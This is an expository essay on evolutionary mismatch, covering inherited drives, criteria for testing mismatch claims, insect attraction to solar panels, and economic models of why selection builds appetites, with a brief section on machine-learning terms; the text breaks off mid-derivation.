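# Evolutionary mismatch: why inherited drives can fail in a changed environment, and what this shows about artificial agents

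## Selection, drives and the argument in outline

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that served an animal's ancestors does worse in the environment where the animal now lives. Biologists apply the idea to bodies and behaviour, in humans and other species. Medical researchers use it to explain why certain diseases are common in rich countries and rare among hunter-gatherers. Psychologists use it to explain appetites and fears that seem out of place in modern life. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how a machine that learned in one setting will behave in another. All of them rely on a few terms from evolutionary theory that people use loosely in everyday speech.

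### Fitness, adaptation and drive

Natural selection happens when organisms differ in some heritable way and the difference affects how many descendants they leave. Fitness measures that effect as the expected contribution of an organism, or of a heritable trait, to later generations. Suppose two birds of one species inherit slightly different beaks, and lightning kills the bird with the better beak before it breeds. The better beak still has the higher fitness, because birds with that beak leave more young on average. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, warns against the common habit of reading fitness as the number of offspring that one individual happens to produce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, are stricter and assign fitness only to inherited designs, not to individuals.

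Inclusive fitness also counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a trait can spread by helping an animal's kin, since kin are likely to carry the same trait. His rule is that helping spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and relative, b is the number of offspring the relative can expect to gain, and c is the number the helper can expect to lose. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If a hungry animal that gives up a meal can expect to have one fewer offspring, a tendency to give that meal to a full sibling will spread only if the sibling can expect to gain more than two.

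An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. Tooby and Cosmides define it by four conditions. The trait develops reliably in each generation, and its genetic basis became established in the species over evolutionary time. It became established because the trait dealt with a stable, recurring feature of the environment, and because it did so in a way that spread its genetic basis better than the alternatives then present in the population. Hunger meets these conditions, since the need for food is a stable and recurring problem for animals. Many inherited traits do not meet them. Bones, for example, are white because the calcium salts that make them hard happen to be white, and the colour gave our ancestors no advantage. Biologists call such a trait a by-product.

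The definition refers only to the past. As Symons stresses, to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its advantage over the alternatives helped to bring it about. Tooby and Cosmides point out that selection going on today will shape future animals but cannot have shaped those now alive. An adaptation can therefore be useless or harmful at present.

Many adaptations are physical structures, but the ones that matter most for the mismatch argument are drives, which are inherited motivations to seek or avoid something for its own sake, as a hungry animal seeks food. A drive fixes what the animal is after but not how the animal gets it, so it can produce behaviour that no ancestor ever performed. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of opening a refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution instilled the hunger, and the person worked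 out how to satisfy it.

### Why a drive evolved and what the animal wants

Biologists explain why foxes get hungry in two ways. The ultimate explanation is historical. Foxes that looked for food when their reserves ran low left more descendants than foxes that did not. The proximate explanation is about the fox's own motives, such as wanting to eat a vole when its stomach is empty. Fitness is part of the ultimate explanation, but the fox's motives need not refer to descendants.

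People confuse the two answers surprisingly easily, and Tooby and Cosmides offer a reason. Under selection, designs that spread better become more common, and from a distance this feedback looks like the pursuit of a goal. Animals really do contain goal-seeking mechanisms, which represent some state of the world and regulate behaviour until that state comes about. The resemblance makes it easy to treat selection and the animal as one thing, and to conclude that organisms must be striving for fitness because selection favours it.

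That conclusion had serious defenders, including the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species might express one deep rule, something like "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". On this view, researchers explain a behaviour by showing how it raises the animal's fitness in its present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides had no objection to this as a thought experiment or a way of generating hypotheses, but they rejected it as a description of how animals work.

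One of Tooby and Cosmides's examples is inbreeding avoidance. Inbreeding harms offspring, so selection favoured some means of avoiding it. People cannot perceive relatedness directly, but among hunter-gatherers the children who grew up in close contact were usually kin. Humans appear to have inherited a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that dampens sexual interest in anyone with whom a person spent the first years of life. The Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. Those children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable partners. Someone who assumed that people maximize fitness would look for a hidden advantage in this avoidance. Tooby and Cosmides think the explanation is complete without one, because the mechanism responded to early companionship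 just as it would have among brothers and sisters.

In 1992 the same two authors summarized the point in a phrase that has outlasted the dispute: individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An organism executes an adaptation when it runs an inherited mechanism on whatever input the present environment supplies. On this view, to explain why a woman salts her eggs, we should ask what sort of taste for salt humans inherited and how that taste matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the past, not how the salt raises her own fitness this morning.

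Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, brought the phrase to a wider readership in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences. His main illustration is a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but a Phillips-head screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer at all, only a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and reproduced. Yudkowsky adds that a person deliberately trying to maximize inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving, whereas people eat cookies because they like them.

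### The argument

With these terms the mismatch argument takes five steps.

1. Natural selection built drives that raised fitness in past environments.
2. Drives respond to cues, which are perceptible features such as sweetness, and do not respond to fitness itself.
3. The environment has changed faster than selection can revise the drives.
4. Some cues have therefore parted from the benefits they used to predict.
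5. So some drives now misfire.

Hunger illustrates the argument. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food did better than those who did not, when such food was scarce. They found it by taste, and sweetness and fattiness were good guides to energy. Farming is only about ten thousand years old and industrial food production much younger, and the inherited taste for sugar and fat has changed little in that time. Sweetness still signals energy, but extra energy no longer benefits many people, who keep wanting sweet food and eat more of it than is good for them.

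The first three steps are factual premises, and any of them could be false for a given drive. The word "some" in the last two limits the conclusion. The argument gives reason to expect trouble only when a change in the environment stops a drive's cue from predicting the benefit it once did. Pain still keeps hands out of fires, for example, because fire still burns flesh. Whether a drive misfires also depends on whether it is judged by fitness, health or what the person wants out of life. A drive can do badly by one of these standards and well by another, and the people who developed the idea did not all use the same one.

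### History of the idea

The oldest version of the idea is called adaptive lag. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, trace it to the founders of the modern synthesis, the merger of Darwin's theory with genetics in the first half of the twentieth century. They saw that selection sometimes fails to keep pace with a changing environment, and that this lag was a plausible explanation for many traits that seemed badly suited to their surroundings.

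The human geneticist James Neel applied this thinking to diet. In 1958, as Griffiths and Bourrat recount, Neel argued that the fat and salt in modern food put new selection pressures on human metabolism and lowered reproductive fitness. He thought that Europeans might already have partly adapted, and that rapid modernization elsewhere could do more damage to health. Four years later he proposed the "thrifty genotype" to explain diabetes. Hunter-gatherers ate irregularly, and a body that released insulin quickly after a meal would have lost less glucose through the kidneys. Neel supposed that when food was always plentiful, the same quick release raised insulin so much that it triggered substances that block insulin, which led to diabetes.

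Neel (1999), in *The "Thrifty Genotype" in 1998*, reports that other laboratories could not confirm the blocking substances except in rare cases, and that the original physiological basis of the hypothesis collapsed. He kept the general idea and broadened it. He came to think that diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity arise when a new way of life disrupts how many genes work together, in combinations that were once adaptive. One name he suggested for these conditions was "civilization syndromes". Neel's experience is a warning for the whole subject, because the broad claim of a mismatch can stay attractive after a particular mechanism behind it has failed.

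In psychology, the idea came from the study of infants. In *Attachment and loss*, Bowlby (1969) introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the conditions in which a species' behaviour evolved. According to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Environment of evolutionary adaptedness*, those conditions for human infants included a mother who carried her baby continuously until it could walk and breast-fed it on demand. The baby's cries and feeding reflexes evolved alongside that care, and together they protected the child. Bowlby was fairly sure that no environment where civilized people now live matches the one where their instinctive behaviour evolved.

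In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides defined Bowlby's term as a statistical composite of the past conditions that bore on a given adaptation, with each condition weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness. They were answering critics who objected that the term leads people to imagine one particular place, usually an African savannah. They said it does not refer to any place, habitat or period. The human eye and the human capacity for language took shape at different times, so under this definition they have somewhat different ancestral environments.

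The word "mismatch" arrived in 1988, when Eaton, Konner and Shostak described people today as Stone Age hunter-gatherers "displaced through time" in *Stone Agers in the Fast Lane*. They compared diet, fitness and disease in industrial countries and traditional societies. Few good studies of pure hunter-gatherers existed, so they also drew on herders and simple farmers as a first approximation. They argued that human genes had hardly changed in ten thousand years while culture had changed almost beyond recognition, and that the resulting mismatch promotes heart disease, diabetes, many cancers and other chronic illnesses that together caused about three quarters of deaths in Western nations.

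Most of these illnesses strike after the reproductive years, so the mismatch has little effect on how many children people have, and Eaton and colleagues said that it was not maladaptation in the classic evolutionary sense. Neel, in 1958, had expected mismatch to reduce reproductive fitness. The two claims need different evidence, and a finding that supports one may be irrelevant to the other. The 1988 programme also drew steady criticism. In *Hunter‐gatherer diets and activity as a model for health promotion*, a retrospective by two of the programme's originators, Konner and Eaton (2023) concede that the effort "has always been controversial".

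Williams and Nesse (1991), in *The Dawn of Darwinian Medicine*, brought the idea into the new field of evolutionary medicine, the study of why natural selection has left bodies open to disease. Mismatch with the modern environment is one of the field's standard explanations. According to Griffiths and Bourrat, that paper and Nesse and Williams's still more influential 1994 book, *Why We Get Sick*, use "mismatch" in the 1988 sense. Biologists now treat the word as interchangeable with "adaptive lag".

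### Three terms from machine learning

Applying the argument to machines requires three more terms. Training is the process that adjusts an artificial agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, until its behaviour scores well. The reward function is the rule that sets the score. For example, a developer who wants a program to find its way out of mazes might award one point for every exit it reaches. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* draws a direct parallel with biology, treating reproductive fitness as a slow outer process that trains a faster learner inside it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained an agent and those it later meets. For example, every training maze might have its exit in the same corner, while the exits of later mazes vary.

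## What counts as a mismatch, and how to test for one

A claim of mismatch compares one trait in two environments. Griffiths and Bourrat express the comparison with four terms: a phenotype P, which is any observable trait of an organism; the environment Em in which the organism actually lives; a reference environment Er; and a standard f for how well the organism does. P is mismatched in Em if it does worse by f there than it would in Er:

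f(P, Em) < f(P, Er)

Er is usually the ancestral environment and f is usually fitness, but other choices are possible. *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, an earlier paper by Bourrat and Griffiths, mentions a proposal to use an optimal environment as the reference instead. Nearly every trait of every animal would then count as mismatched, since few animals live in the best surroundings they could have.

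Read literally, the formula also applies to too many traits. If a drought kills the voles a fox eats, the fox is worse off, and so every one of its traits, including the colour of its tail, does worse than in the old environment. Yet nobody would call the tail mismatched. The idea is useful only if it is limited to losses that the trait itself causes, so anyone who claims a mismatch needs to know how the trait produces the harm.

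### The standard can change the verdict

Whether a trait is mismatched can depend on the choice of f. The human sexual drive leads to fewer children in a society with contraception than it otherwise would, so it does worse than it used to when f is fitness, but it may do better when f is the welfare of the people who have the drive. Many diseases of old age, by contrast, harm welfare but, as Eaton and colleagues noted, hardly affect fitness.

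In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) accept either fitness or well-being as the standard, and count a late-life disease as a mismatch if a changed environment causes it. Bourrat and Griffiths are stricter. They argue that explicit definitions in evolutionary medicine consistently use fitness, and that researchers switch to well-being mainly when writing for the public. This is hard to reconcile with the 1988 paper by Eaton and colleagues, which used "mismatch" for the cause of such late-life diseases.

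Biological standards can also conflict. Griffiths and Bourrat point to nutrition research in which lifespan, lifetime number of offspring and immune strength each peak at a different balance of protein, fat and carbohydrate. Selection tuned appetite to a compromise among the three. A researcher who measured only lifespan could mistake that compromise for a defect.

### When development guesses wrong

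Some animals develop the wrong body for their surroundings even though their species' environment hasn't changed since it evolved. Water fleas can grow defensive armour when they detect chemicals released by predators. The armour uses resources that could have gone into reproduction, so a flea that grows it and then ends up in a pool with no predators would have done better without it.

This happens because the flea has to either grow armour or not before it knows whether it will meet predators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armoured flea leaves 60 young in a pool with predators and 80 in a pool without them, while an unarmoured flea leaves 20 and 100. Armour then adds 40 young if predators are present and loses 20 if they are not. Let p be the probability of predators, given the smell. Growing armour is better on average whenever 40p > 20(1 − p), or p is above one third. If the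 smell signals real danger only half the time, growing armour is still the best response on average, even though half the fleas that grow it will each leave 20 fewer young than they would have without it.

So even a perfectly adapted animal makes mistakes at a predictable rate in its ancestral environment. The same reasoning explains why many of the body's defences, such as fever or anxiety, go off when they aren't needed. Evolutionary medicine calls this the smoke detector principle, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every fire will also react to burnt toast.

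Griffiths and Bourrat call the flea's case a simple developmental mismatch. The reference environment is another pool in the same landscape, and the standard is the number of young an individual actually has. In an evolutionary mismatch, the reference environment is the ancestral one, and the standard is the average success of all individuals with the trait. One animal doing badly is therefore not evidence of evolutionary mismatch, and neither is a high error rate. The researcher has to show that the errors have become more frequent or more harmful than they were when the trait evolved.

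The two kinds can occur together. When a change in the environment breaks the link between an early cue and later conditions, most of a population may develop in the wrong way at once. Griffiths and Bourrat call this an evolutionary developmental mismatch, and one of their examples is infant feeding. Babies learn which tastes to like partly from flavours in their mother's milk. Formula lacks the flavours of vegetables, so a baby raised on it may learn to avoid them.

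Neel's thrifty genotype hypothesis explains type 2 diabetes as an evolutionary mismatch, while the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, which Hales and Barker proposed in 1992, explains it as a developmental one. On their account, a fetus whose mother is badly nourished receives signs that food is scarce and develops a metabolism suited to scarcity. If the child then grows up with plenty to eat, that metabolism raises the risk of diabetes and obesity.

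A seven-month famine in the German-occupied Netherlands towards the end of the Second World War provided a natural test. Children who were in the womb during the famine were born into a country where food soon became plentiful again, and decades later they had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues interpret this as a normal response to a misleading cue. They argue that food before birth was in the past a good guide to food throughout life, but that this famine was a poor guide because it ended so quickly. However, hunger in the womb might instead have damaged the children's development, which would also raise their rate of disease. The two explanations make different predictions, and Lloyd and colleagues say that later research favours the misleading-cue explanation. Bourrat and Griffiths are more guarded about the thrifty phenotype in general and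 say that many empirical questions about it remain open.

The psychology review *Two Different Mismatches* similarly distinguishes a gap between a person's childhood and adult surroundings from a gap between ancestral and modern ones. It adds that people differ genetically in how strongly their upbringing affects them, so the same gap could make one person ill and leave another unharmed.

### The evidence a mismatch needs

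Lloyd and colleagues make the same comparison with slightly different letters, using T for the trait, E1 for the environment in which it evolved, and E2 for the new one. They ask anyone who proposes an evolutionary mismatch to supply the following.

- The population in question, and the trait T, with some evidence that organisms inherit it.
- A description of E1, with evidence that T existed there and that it was helpful, neutral or harmful.
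- The feature of E2 that causes trouble, with evidence that T now does harm, by fitness or by welfare.
- A mechanism that connects the trait to its effect in each environment.

Few studies supply all of this, and Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree. They also include cases in which T was useless in the past. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fearless birds wasted less time on false alarms, or perhaps because mutations that reduced fear did no harm there and accumulated. When rats or cats arrive, the birds are in equal danger whichever explanation is right. The argument about drives needs the stronger condition that the trait once raised fitness.

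Their model case is insects that live in water when young and fly as adults. The adults have to find water again to breed, and many find it by polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Sunlight becomes horizontally polarized when it reflects off a pond. For most of these insects' history, few other large surfaces had this effect. Asphalt, dark cars, glass buildings and solar panels now have it too, often more strongly than water. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) report in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* that light reflected by natural water is 30 to 70 per cent polarized, compared with 80 to 99 per cent for common artificial surfaces.

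In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested whether this explains why insects gather on solar panels. They compared how panels and water polarize light, then gave several species a choice of surfaces. The insects preferred the panels to water and even laid their eggs on them. When the team added white borders, which do not polarize light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Lloyd and colleagues take this to mean that the insects' eyes evolved to pick out fairly large bodies of water, so a shiny patch inside a small dull frame does not trigger the response.

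The borders are the most persuasive part of the study. Measurements show that panels polarize light, and choice tests show that insects are attracted to them, but panels are also dark, smooth and warm, which could also explain the attraction. A thin white border changes the pattern of polarized light much more than it changes these other properties. Two later experiments altered the surface itself. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes panel covers that copy the microscopic texture of rose petals. Horseflies and one species of mayfly hardly landed on these covers. In *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) found that a matte finish reduced the polarized light but helped only some aquatic insects.

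The evidence of harm in the new environment is thinner than it first seems. An egg laid on glass will not hatch, so the harm to an individual insect is beyond doubt. But the standard for an evolutionary mismatch is average fitness, and that depends on how many females of a population ever come across a panel. Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, carried a summary of the 2010 study which points out that the researchers measured attraction and did not measure effects on reproduction. (The same summary puts the cost of the white grid at about 1.8 per cent of the panel's performance, a modest price if the losses of insects turn out to be large.)

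The dragonfly study by Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues also shows limits to how far the result generalizes. They set out four kinds of tray beside ponds and streams at twenty sites in western Mexico. Two kinds were painted green and polarized up to about 80 per cent of the light they reflected, and two had a shiny steel base and polarized about 20 per cent. One of each pair held water and the other was dry, so the team could distinguish responses to polarization from responses to water. Some species preferred the strongly polarizing trays, while others went by water or colour. At every locality, only some of the species living there came to the trays. The team had expected insects near towns, where there are parked cars, to have become warier of artificial surfaces than insects in a nature reserve, but they found few significant differences.

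This does not overturn the earlier result, because the team observed 130 males and only 6 females, and recorded perching, patrolling and fighting but not egg-laying. It does show why the first item on the list is a population. "Aquatic insects" is too broad a group for the claim, since some are easily fooled by polarized light and others seem to check for something else.

Human cases are harder at every step. Lloyd and colleagues discuss atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, which may hardly have existed before farming. If so, the disease cannot be the trait that evolved in E1, and T has to be some set of older traits, perhaps in digestion or immunity, that produce the disease on a modern diet. The population is also uncertain. It might be the people who left Africa some 60,000 years ago, or one group that has lived on a particular diet for the last 3,000 years.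 Nor can researchers create a human who dislikes sugar and fat and see how that person would have fared in the past. They have to compare living populations instead, and present-day hunter-gatherers are an imperfect stand-in for ancient ones.

### Which ancestral environment?

Critics of evolutionary psychology, including the philosopher David Buller and the biologists Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown, have objected that no single ancestral environment existed. A species can live in many habitats while a trait is evolving. Researchers cannot establish that the present environment differs from the past one unless they know what the past one was like.

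The usual definition of the ancestral environment is Tooby and Cosmides's weighted summary of past conditions. Griffiths and Bourrat make this more exact by treating the summary as a set of parameters in a model of natural selection. For example, biologists who study how people adapted to high altitude try to find out which populations lived at what heights and for how long, and the parameters summarize what they learn. Griffiths and Bourrat admit that some authors thought of the ancestral environment as a fixed list of conditions, and they count the 1988 paper by Eaton and colleagues as an example.

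The periods that matter for different traits can be very far apart. RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen, and it still reacts with oxygen, which harms the plant. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms share them. The ability to digest milk as an adult, however, spread in parts of Europe and Africa only after people there began to keep dairy animals.

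Milk also illustrates a second objection, from niche construction theory. Organisms alter their surroundings as well as adapting to them. Herders changed their own food supply, which then favoured adults who could digest milk. If a population helps to make its environment, it seems wrong to say that the population then adapted to it. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that niche construction adds to the theory of adaptation without replacing it. The model needs two linked equations, one for how the environment changes the population and one for how the population changes the environment. The first equation still describes adaptation, although the past becomes harder to summarize in a single average.

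I see no logical fault in these replies, but they leave a practical problem. A weighted average is only as good as the information used to calculate it, and Griffiths and Bourrat themselves say that the need to estimate the parameters limits the rigorous use of mismatch explanations. The safest cases involve a condition that stayed much the same throughout human evolution and then changed within recorded history. Their example is intestinal worms, which nearly all our ancestors had and hardly anyone in rich countries has now. We have much poorer evidence about the size of ancestral groups or how our ancestors courted.

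The word "novel" causes a related difficulty, because almost anything can count as new or old depending on how it is described. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa has classed vegetarianism and liberalism as new in evolutionary terms. This is understandable, because until recently all our ancestors ate meat and few of them went out of their way to help distant strangers. But vegetarianism can also be described as a food taboo, which every known society has, and liberalism might be an extension of the sharing that hunter-gatherers practise within a band.

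Whether something is new depends on the trait in question. A diet without animal products is new for the parts of the body that depend on vitamin B12, which ancestral humans got from animal food, but it is not new for a tendency to follow the food rules of one's group. A solar panel counts as novel for a mayfly because it reflects polarized light where there is no water, and it would do so however old the technology was. Someone who cannot name the trait and the cue cannot tell whether a feature of modern life is novel, and is probably not yet proposing a testable mismatch.

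### Just-so stories

In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called evolutionary explanations that rest on plausibility alone "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots. A year later, he and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists accepted a story of adaptation if it was consistent with natural selection, and that when one story failed they invented another. Mismatch stories are especially easy to invent, because modern life has many troubles and little is known about much of the human past.

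Lloyd and colleagues argue that a "just-so story" is simply an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out as one. An evolutionary hypothesis about heart disease, for example, leads researchers to study foods that are common now but were once rare, and the few populations that still eat as people did before farming. They see no reason to think such hypotheses are less testable than others. This is fair as far as it goes, but Gould and Lewontin were criticizing people who proposed evolutionary explanations and didn't go on to test them.

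Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller defence in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*. They set two conditions that a hypothesis must meet for evidence to be able to refute it. Its predictions must be concrete enough for some obtainable observation to contradict them, and they must follow from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis could still be true when a prediction fails, the second condition is not met, and testing that prediction does not test the hypothesis.

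They then list three well-known hypotheses that researchers tested and refuted. The first was that women's taste in men shifts around ovulation, as part of a strategy of getting good genes from one man and support from another. The second was that men without access to partners are more likely to commit rape. The third, an application of Hamilton's rule, was that genes for male homosexuality persist because gay men help their relatives raise more children. These refutations disprove the charge that such hypotheses can never fail.

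All three are less help to the idea of mismatch in particular, because they are claims about what a trait is for and don't depend on comparing an old environment with a new one. A mismatch hypothesis has to pass a test of what the trait is for and a second test of what has changed. The solar panel hypothesis passes the check that Costello and colleagues recommend, because if white borders had made no difference, it would have been very hard to keep believing that the pattern of polarized light drew the insects. "Modern people are unhappy because they have Stone Age minds" fails the check, because no particular finding about unhappiness would count against it.

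Costello and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey in which 111 academics rated the statement that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable. The average was 2.89 on a five-point scale. Costello and colleagues see this as a worrying sign of a common misconception, but an average so near the middle could equally come from people who were unsure or divided.

Their account of how the field makes progress is more open to dispute. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists rightly protect the central ideas of a research programme and revise the more specific theories around them. In this case the central idea is evolution by natural selection, which a failed hypothesis about ovulation does not threaten. That seems reasonable, because natural selection has overwhelming support from elsewhere. But the general claim that modern humans are mismatched to their surroundings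 rests only on its individual cases, so when one of them fails, as Neel's first account of diabetes did, the general claim should lose some credibility.

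## Why selection builds drives instead of a wish for descendants

The second step of the mismatch argument holds that drives respond to cues and not to fitness. Tooby and Cosmides defended this as a description of how animals work, but their account leaves open why selection didn't build an animal that wanted only descendants and worked out from its circumstances how to get them. Such an animal would stop wanting sweet food once sweet food stopped helping it reproduce. If selection could build it, we would expect it to out-reproduce an animal with fixed appetites, and the mismatch argument would fail at its second step.

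Economists have studied this puzzle with particular precision because their standard model of a person is an agent that ranks outcomes by a score, called utility, and picks the best one it can get. The object of a drive is something that has utility for its own sake. Economists therefore ask why food, sex and warmth have utility of their own, when biologically they are only means to offspring.

### Too few offspring, too late

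Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an animal guided only by how many offspring it has would be bad at learning. If it moved to a new valley and found two unfamiliar foods, it would have to live on each for a while and count the resulting young to compare them. Most animals that survive to breed do little more than replace themselves, so these counts would be small and depend heavily on luck.

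Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B has the odds reversed. An individual that doesn't know these odds tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and a tie also has probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. One experimenter in three therefore settles on the worse option, while an individual born preferring A never does. After the trial, experimenters average 14/9 offspring and those born preferring A average 5/3. In an asexual species, even this 7 per cent difference would double the ratio of those born preferring A to experimenters in about ten generations.

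An inborn liking for A is no help where A doesn't grow, so Robson's own model uses a more general goal. The individual faces a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble pays out in food, and food raises the rate at which offspring arrive. The individual collects many payouts, so it soon finds out which gamble is better if its utility function values food in proportion to the offspring it brings. Selection can build in this value because it stayed the same over many generations, but the individual has to learn the odds because they are local. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) adds that any rule that does best whatever the odds must behave as if it used this same utility function.

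Birds can learn in this way. Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some reward early on to learn more about the options, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible total. A great tit could not do this if its only feedback were the broods it produced.

Offspring also arrive too late to guide an animal's decisions. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that fitness is determined over a longer period than the life of the animal making the decision. An animal can judge a meal within the hour, but its grandchildren may be born after its death.

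Robson compares utility to the scoring system of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting position by the pieces left and how they stood. Programmers can derive such scores from the records of many complete games, by measuring how much each piece contributed to winning. A rook is only a means to checkmate, but a program that valued nothing except checkmate would have no idea what to do on move five. (The scores also depend on the rules staying the same, since a change in how rooks move would make the old value of a rook wrong.)

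### What a wish for descendants would require

Robson's argument is about learning from results. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask more generally when it would be best for an agent to value only reproductive success.

In their model an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a piece of food. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, where success might mean living long enough to reproduce. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability q. The agent forms an estimate of each probability from what it perceives. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and accepting has an extra utility a, whatever happens afterwards. When a is zero, the agent eats only because it thinks that eating will help. When a is positive, it also likes to eat. It accepts whenever

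a + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0.

The best value of a makes the agent indifferent in exactly those cases where accepting and rejecting are actually equally good on average. If the agent always interprets its evidence correctly, its estimates are already right in those cases, so the best a is zero and a wish for success alone is ideal. If the agent misreads its evidence, the best a is almost never zero, because its errors would have to cancel out at the point of indifference.

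One of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples shows how an appetite can partly make up for ignorance. The agent perceives p perfectly, so it can judge the food in front of it, and p varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one occasion to the next. The agent knows nothing about the danger of going without, because q is always 1/3 but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent values only success, it succeeds half the time. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best a is 1/3, and working through the probabilities gives a success rate of about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the appetite recovers a little under half of the success lost through ignorance.

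The agent in this example overestimates its chances without food, but the result doesn't depend on that. In another example, the agent is right on average about both probabilities, and a drive still helps because a small extra liking for food changes only close decisions.

Samuelson and Swinkels think it is far harder for selection to improve an agent's knowledge than to shape its tastes. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. But selection would have to assemble an enormous amount of correct information by trial and error to build a brain that already knows how vitamin A affects each part of the body and eventually the number of healthy births. One person couldn't learn all this in a lifetime either.

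On this account, a drive's strength need not match the importance of its object. People need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and can see what leads to it. A drive should be strong where an animal's own judgement would go wrong, especially if the animal would not discover the mistake in time. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Eating a poisonous mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is deadlier per exposure, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will almost certainly survive and learn of the mistake by getting ill. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp gets no warning, and has about a 50% chance of having died after 700 crossings.

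### Temptation without mismatch

The same model offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter's judgement about whether to hunt today is fairly good, since it draws on recent news of game and weather. The judgement that a meal can safely be skipped because food is plentiful is much less reliable, since famine can follow many good years. Selection should therefore leave the decision to hunt mostly to the hunter's judgement but produce a much stronger urge to eat meat that is already there, a difference that a single liking for meat cannot create.

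Samuelson and Swinkels show that a drive can solve this problem by responding to what is in sight. In one of their numerical examples, the best push towards accepting food is 1/8 when the agent still has to hunt it and 3/8 when it is at hand. An agent has both pushes if it has a liking of 1/8 for eating and feels a loss of 1/4 whenever it leaves visible food uneaten. Its behavior will then look irrational in some cases. For example, it may prefer a room without cashews to a room with them, even if it is certain that it would not eat any, because resisting them is unpleasant.

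Samuelson and Swinkels warn against treating this kind of inner conflict as an evolutionary error or simply as a product of mismatch. In their model, the conflict exists in the ancestral environment, where it improves the agent's decisions. They accept that mismatch also happens, and that appetites formed under scarcity help explain why many people now struggle not to overeat. But the struggle alone is not evidence of a mismatch. A researcher would still have to show, as Lloyd and colleagues require, that giving in does more harm now than it used to. The model shows that temptation could have been useful, but not whether human temptation evolved for this reason.

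### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how strong a drive should be. They first set aside two designs that would make drives unnecessary. An individual who knew everything relevant to fitness could simply want offspring, but people are not born knowing such things as that a partner's immune system affects their children's health. There is some evidence, though, that partners with compatible immune systems smell good to each other. An automaton with a ready-made response to every situation would not need to want anything, but the list of responses would be immense.

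Their own design combines two sources of information. Let x be the individual's choice and σ the choice that would be best in the circumstances. Realized fitness is

y = −(x − σ)²,

which is zero when the choice is exactly right and falls with the square of the error. Nobody observes σ directly. Inherited information amounts to an estimate s with variance vs, where variance is the average squared error. The individual's own senses provide a separate estimate t with variance vt. Both errors follow the usual bell curve, and there is no other information about σ.

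When losses grow with the square of the error, the best choice is the average value of σ given all the evidence. That average weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

x = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/vs) / (1/vs + 1/vt).

The individual cannot do this calculation, because it doesn't know s. Selection can still shape what the individual wants. Rayo and Robson show that it will make the best choice if it has the utility

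U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)².

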